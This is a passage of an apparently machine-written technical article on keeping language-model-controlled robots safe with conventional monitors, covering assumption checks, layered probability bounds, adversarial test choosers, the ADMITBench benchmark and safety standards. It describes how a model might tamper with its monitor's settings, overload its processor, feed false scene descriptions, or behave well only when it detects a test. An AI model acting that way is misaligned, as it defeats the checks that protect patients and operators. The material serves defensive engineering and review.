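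The opposing argument is that a limit protects only the properties someone specified. MCAS stayed within its limit for each activation throughout both accidents. A small permitted change can also have a large effect, depending on where it happens. A metre of drift makes no difference in an empty corridor but could block a doorway.

Limits on each machine can also miss the combined effect of many machines. Suppose a hospital group has 500 robots that all use the same model, and each makes 50 trips a day. A two-minute delay per trip is within each robot's limit but adds up to 833 hours a day across the group. One manipulated message that reached all the robots could stop them all at once. A rule that no more than a tenth of them may stand idle at once would help, but it needs a central system that can fail, and robots whose way is blocked would stay idle despite the rule.

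The first argument is convincing for harms that shrink as the limit tightens, such as delay, drift and wear. It fails when a single permitted choice can cause the harm. Halving the robot's range of speeds does not stop it from taking medicine to the wrong patient, so the nurse has to confirm the room and the tray, however tight the other limits are.

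## Checking the assumptions and testing the whole system

Limits on the language model help only while they hold, and every proof about the ward robot depends on assumptions about its brakes, sensors and computer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, warn that assumptions about a system's environment are often the most difficult and error-prone part of the project. Someone has to test physical conditions, such as the floor, because a theorem prover can't.

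### Five assumptions and how to check them

| Assumption | How it can fail | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The plant model matches the machine | Water or a heavy load weakens the braking | Measure braking in the worst permitted conditions |
| The state estimate is correct | The scanner misses a glass door, or its reading arrives late | Place objects at known distances and compare independent sensors |
| The monitor runs in time | Another program occupies the processor | Overload the computer on purpose and record the longest delay |
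| The language model can't alter the monitor, its inputs or its settings | The model can write to a settings file or a shared map | Attempt each change with the model's own permissions |
| The specification says what people meant | It permits stopping in a doorway | Ask staff to judge concrete trips, then compare their answers with the specification's |

The ward robot's proof assumes braking at 1 m/s². If a wet floor halves the braking, the clearance the robot needs at 1 m/s rises from 1.91 to 3.62 metres, which is farther than its scanner reliably detects people. Ordinary trips rarely need full braking, so worn brakes could go unnoticed for weeks. A test stop at the start of each shift would reveal worn brakes, but not water that someone spills an hour later. To cover spills, the proof has to assume the weaker braking all the time, which lowers the top speed the scanner can support from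 about 1.4 to 0.85 m/s.

An accurate sensor reading can still mislead the controller if it is old. If the robot and a person approach each other at 1 m/s each, a reading that is 0.2 seconds old overstates the gap by 0.4 metres. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which covers uncrewed aircraft, requires designers to check independently measured values against known models of behaviour. For example, if a robot's measured wheel speed is 1 m/s towards a wall, the scanner's distance reading should fall by 0.1 metres every tenth of a second. If it doesn't, the scanner has failed or the wheels are slipping, and the robot should stop in either case.

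Response time needs an upper bound, because an average can hide a single dangerously late response. In Desai and colleagues' drone simulations, every crash happened because the computer ran the backup controller too late. ASTM requires designers to account for the whole delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

To check that the language model can't interfere with the monitor, engineers should list everything the model can write to, then try to disrupt the monitor using only those permissions. For example, they could try to set $V$, the assumed maximum speed of people, to zero. The attempt should fail and leave a record. They could also try to start so many computations that the monitor runs late, which requires no access to the monitor. Running the monitor on its own processor prevents this.

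The specification is the hardest to check. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers can, in principle, be certain that a design meets its requirements, but they can't be as sure that the requirements are right. Staff who didn't write the specification can look for gaps by judging specific trips, such as one where the robot waits ten seconds in a doorway. If they reject a trip that the specification permits, the engineers have found a gap to fix.

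### When the same model supplies the request and the evidence

Suppose the hospital lets the robot exceed 0.6 m/s only when nobody in the corridor is on crutches. The language model processes the camera image, reports that nobody is, and requests 1 m/s. Software checks the request against the report and approves it. If the model missed someone on crutches, that one mistake caused both the dangerous request and the false report used to approve it.

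A check that relies on the model's own description adds almost no protection. If the model overlooks the patient in 2% of these scenes, the check fails in the same 2%, and an attacker who can manipulate the image could make it fail every time. If a separate detector independently overlooked the patient in 2% of the scenes, both it and the model would fail in only 0.04%.

A second language model may help less than engineers expect. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that leading models share much of their training data, so their failures remain partly linked.

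The *ADMITBench* white paper recommends trusting evidence because of its source, never because the model calls it trustworthy. This is easy for distances, which a laser scanner can measure, but not for crutches. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard that perceives its surroundings is often difficult to build without machine learning. On the ward, the robot could stay at 0.6 m/s unless a nurse confirms that the corridor is clear. If the hospital lets the model's report raise the speed instead, the rule about crutches is only as reliable as the model's ability to detect them, and nobody should list it as a proved property.

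Engineers can test whether a proof depends on the language model by keeping the real scene and replacing the model's description of it with the most reassuring false one. If a supposedly proved property then fails, the proof depended on the model.

### Combining the guarantees of separate layers

Bensalem and colleagues propose dividing a system's safety checks into three layers, according to when the information each check needs becomes available. In their example, a care robot has to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18. Before it sets off, the first layer checks the plan against the request and the rules, and rejects a route through a bathroom with the camera on. The second layer checks the current surroundings, and blocks room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls distance and force while the robot moves.

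Under its contract, each layer delivers its guarantee with a stated probability if its assumptions hold, and the next layer takes that guarantee as its own assumption. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can replace all three, because permission must be given before the robot acts, while its actual motion can be checked only once it moves.

In their illustration, the three layers succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. If engineers don't know how the failures overlap, they have to allow for the worst case, in which no two failures ever coincide and the failure rates simply add up:

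$$P(\text{all three succeed}) \ge 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 - 2 = 0.77$$

A better estimate uses each layer's success rate on the runs that the earlier layers handled correctly. If the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the other two might succeed 94% and 96% of the time on what remains, which gives

$$0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 \approx 0.857$$

The paper also wrongly presents 0.83 as a lower bound, based on each pair of layers failing together in 2% of runs. When all three layers fail in the same run, the formula subtracts that run three times, once for each layer, and adds it back three times, once for each pair, so it counts the run as safe. The exact figure with the same overlaps is 0.826. The 0.857 implies a different overlap, with the first two layers failing together in 4.3% of runs. Without better data, engineers should use 0.77.

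Strengthening two layers may not make up for a weakness in the remaining one. If the second layer's success rate drops to 75%, the lower bound falls to 0.62, and raising the other two layers' rates to 99% increases it only to 0.73.

When the layers check different things and all of them must succeed, fewer runs fail if the layers' failures happen in the same runs than if they happen in different ones. Coinciding failures do the most damage when one check exists to catch another's mistakes, as with the patient on crutches.

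The ward robot's collision proof avoids much of this problem because it holds whatever the language model chooses and depends only on its own assumptions. Suppose the braking is too weak on 0.01% of trips, the scanner misses somebody on 0.02% and the monitor runs late on 0.005%. If these are the only ways the assumptions can fail, the chance of a collision the proof should have excluded is at most 0.035% per trip, whether or not the failures are related.

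Such percentages are hard to obtain for a language model. Standard statistical bounds assume independent observations, but each step of a model's run depends on the steps before it. Bensalem and colleagues describe several methods that tolerate some dependence, but none yet handles different layers, changing behaviour and shared failures together. Estimation errors also add up. If each of the three success rates is overestimated by 2 percentage points, the true lower bound is 0.71 instead of 0.77. Replacing the language model means estimating its rates again from new runs. Bensalem and colleagues therefore present their formulas as a target for certification rather than as certificates ready to deploy.

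### Replacing the language model with worse choosers

Tests with the intended language model show how the robot usually behaves, but the limits also have to work when the model behaves badly. Engineers should therefore run the same trips several times and put something else in the model's place:

1. Disconnect the model, so that the default settings provide a baseline.
2. Use a random chooser, which sends permitted values in combinations that nobody thought to test.
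3. Hold each setting at its lowest or highest permitted value, in every combination.
4. Use an optimiser, a program that searches for the sequence of choices that does the most harm.
5. Reconnect the language model and compare.

The limits chosen earlier let the model set the ward robot's top speed between 0.4 and 1 m/s and add a metre of clearance for up to 30 seconds. Patients sit a metre from the robot's path along the last ten metres of its 60-metre trip. There, the collision-avoiding controller slows the robot to about 0.54 m/s even if the model requests a higher speed.

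| Chooser | What it does | Trip time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the top speed at 1 m/s | About 69 s |
| Random | Picks new values every two seconds | Typically about 91 s |
| Fixed extremes | Sets 0.4 m/s and requests the extra metre from the start | 150 s |
| Optimiser | Sets 0.4 m/s and saves the extra metre until the robot is beside the patients | 180 s |

With fixed extremes, the 30-second allowance runs out in an empty stretch of corridor, where the extra clearance does not slow the robot. The optimiser does more harm with the same allowance because it makes the request only when that will stop the robot. A team that tested only the random chooser would expect trips about half as long as the worst one.

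The optimiser must be able to do everything the language model can do, including staying silent, making invalid requests and describing the scene falsely. Engineers should compare the worst behaviour it finds with the worst permitted behaviour they calculated, for example from a reachable set. If the optimiser finds something worse, the calculation is wrong. If it finds nothing nearly as bad, the calculation may be too cautious or the search too weak. A search can miss the worst case, so its result can't replace the calculated bound.

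For each chooser, engineers should record four things:

- *Violations* of the proved properties. There should be none with any chooser, and even one means that an assumption or the software has failed.
- *Task loss*, such as extra minutes or missed deliveries compared with the baseline. The worst trip matters as well as the average.
- *Intervention rate*, the share of commands that a shield or filter changes. If an optimiser keeps sending forbidden commands and the rate is zero, the filter probably isn't connected.
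- *Time under backup*. A system can avoid every violation because its backup did nearly all the driving, in which case the test has revealed little about normal operation.

The same trips are then worth repeating with one assumption broken at a time, for example with a wet floor or a delayed sensor. Most of these tests belong in simulation, but some must be done on the physical robot, because a simulator built from the plant model can't reveal errors in that model.

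### What a clean test record proves

A test of 480 scenarios, as many as SafeTap used for its walking robots, may sound thorough. If the chance of a violation in each scenario is $p$ and the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no violations is $(1-p)^{480}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/480} \approx 0.62\%$$

Even with a clean record, the violation rate could therefore be as high as about one in 160 scenarios. If each scenario represents a trip and the robot makes 50 trips a day, that is about one violation every three days. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 trips would take about 30,000 clean trips, or 600 days at that pace.

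Engineers also have to count the scenarios correctly. If 480 decisions come from only ten trips, the test contains at most ten independent scenarios, and ten clean trips give an upper bound of 26% per trip. The scenarios must also resemble later use, since clean runs on dry floors are not evidence that the system works on wet floors.

Test results also depend on what makes the choices. Runs without failures when choices are made at random don't bound the failure rate when an optimiser makes them, and a harmful language model might behave well whenever it detects a test. So a bound from testing can't replace a proof that covers every permitted choice.

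Bloomfield and Rushby show that testing alone falls far short for critical systems. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, its chance of running that long again without failing is only about 50%. Commercial aircraft need a catastrophic failure rate below one per billion hours, which would take around 115,000 years of testing to support.

A clean test supports a stronger conclusion when engineers already have evidence that the system is safe. If they are already 95% confident that it has no dangerous faults, a clean test lets them expect about ten times as many clean hours afterwards. That confidence has to come from understanding how the system works. Engineers can reach it for a simple, conventionally engineered monitor, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that they may not be able to for systems with machine-learning components. An hour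 of testing can therefore support a stronger conclusion about the ward robot's monitor than about its language model.

### ADMITBench and its gates

A model that advises the operators of a chemical plant might correctly recognise that a reactor is losing cooling, yet recommend a response that relies on a faulty flow meter. *ADMITBench* assesses the recommendation separately from the diagnosis. The model fills in a structured record of its proposed action, and conventional software applies a series of checks:

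| Tier | Question | Role |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete and valid? | Hard gate |
| T1 | Is the evidence available, current and consistent with the plant's state? | Hard gate |
| T2 | Does the record address the relevant hazard, or pass the decision to somebody who can? | Hard gate |
| T3 | Do the model's authority and the plant's procedures permit the action? | Hard gate |
| T4 | Are the predicted physical consequences acceptable? | Hard gate |
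| T5 | How useful is the action compared with other acceptable ones? | Ranking only |
| T6 | Can a reviewer reconstruct the verdict? | Audit only |

An action that fails any hard gate gets no overall score, so a persuasive explanation can't make up for a missing permission. Each plant's profile fixes how far ahead T4 forecasts, so a model can't use a shorter forecast that leaves out delayed harm. The model may have authority only to advise, to propose limited corrections for a person to approve, or to propose actions within a set operating range. This authority can shrink during an incident, but model output claiming that a broader action is necessary can't expand it. Holding, checking further and escalating all count as valid actions.

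The first release, from August 2026, covers a stirred-tank reactor and a distillation column. One of the column cases requires the model to escalate because it lacks the authority to act. The white paper reports no results for any language model, so it offers no evidence yet about how often a correct diagnosis leads to an unacceptable action. The developers plan to evaluate several models and try the method on a larger simulated plant.

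For now, the same project wrote both plant profiles, and the release has no held-out cases, so a developer could tune a model to the published ones. The white paper states that the benchmark is not a certified plant protection layer. A pass means one proposed action met one plant's encoded rules. That result can help an engineer compare models, but it doesn't stop a dangerous command in a working plant.

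### What standards and official guidance require

F3269 is a close match for a machine that combines an unverified component with a trusted backup. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. It requires designers to calculate where the protection works and to use the system only there:

$$D_{\text{protected}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{\text{backup},i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{\text{monitor},j}\Big)$$

Each $D_{\text{backup}}$ is the set of conditions that a backup can handle, and each $D_{\text{monitor}}$ is the set of conditions in which a monitor can detect trouble. If the ward robot's monitor works in corridors and lifts, but its backup is safe only in corridors, the robot has to stay out of lifts.

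The switch must respond only to commands from the monitor, and exactly one controller may have control at any time. The monitor and the backup can't use unverified data until another trusted component has checked it. Designers must also prevent harmful jolts during switching and detect failures of the protective components. ASTM recommends, but doesn't require, an acceptable false alarm rate and measures against frequent switching. The standard leaves the integration of hardware and software to other processes. These rules were written for aircraft, but a hospital could borrow them.

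For industrial equipment, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) offers stricter but voluntary advice. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it with other US agencies and partners in six countries. The guidance concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. It also advises operators to:

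- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop
- keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, with set thresholds for doing so
- test on dedicated equipment first, then on realistic hardware outside production, and only then in production
- log the AI's decisions under an identity of its own.

The ward robot follows the advice on safety decisions if a conventional monitor makes those decisions. The advice on human involvement is harder to apply, since the nurse confirms the room and the tray but doesn't approve each change of speed.

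Australia's cyber security centre and agencies in four other countries wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) about AI agents in general. It advises organisations to anticipate failures, maintain continuous oversight and consider lower-risk ways to handle repetitive tasks. In July, ASD (2026) recommended giving agents in cyber defence only the permissions they need and requiring human approval for high-impact actions.

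International standards for this arrangement are still developing. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, covers, among other things, conventional safety functions for equipment under AI control. A technical specification with the same title is in preparation, and ISO/IEC closed voting on a committee draft of its application examples in April 2026.

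### A reviewer's checklist

- What exactly did the engineers prove, and for which range of settings?
- Which measurements support each number in the proof, such as the braking rate and the longest delay?
- Has anyone tried to change the monitor, its inputs or its settings with the language model's permissions?
- Does any safety check rely on a description that the language model supplied?
- What does the machine do when the model is late, silent or wrong about the format?
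- How bad is the worst permitted behaviour, and did an optimiser find anything worse?
- What were the violations, task loss, intervention rate and time under backup with each chooser?
- How many independent scenarios did the tests include, and what failure rate do they leave possible?
- Which harms have no limit, and who agreed to accept them?
- Which changes to the model, the machine or the building require new tests?
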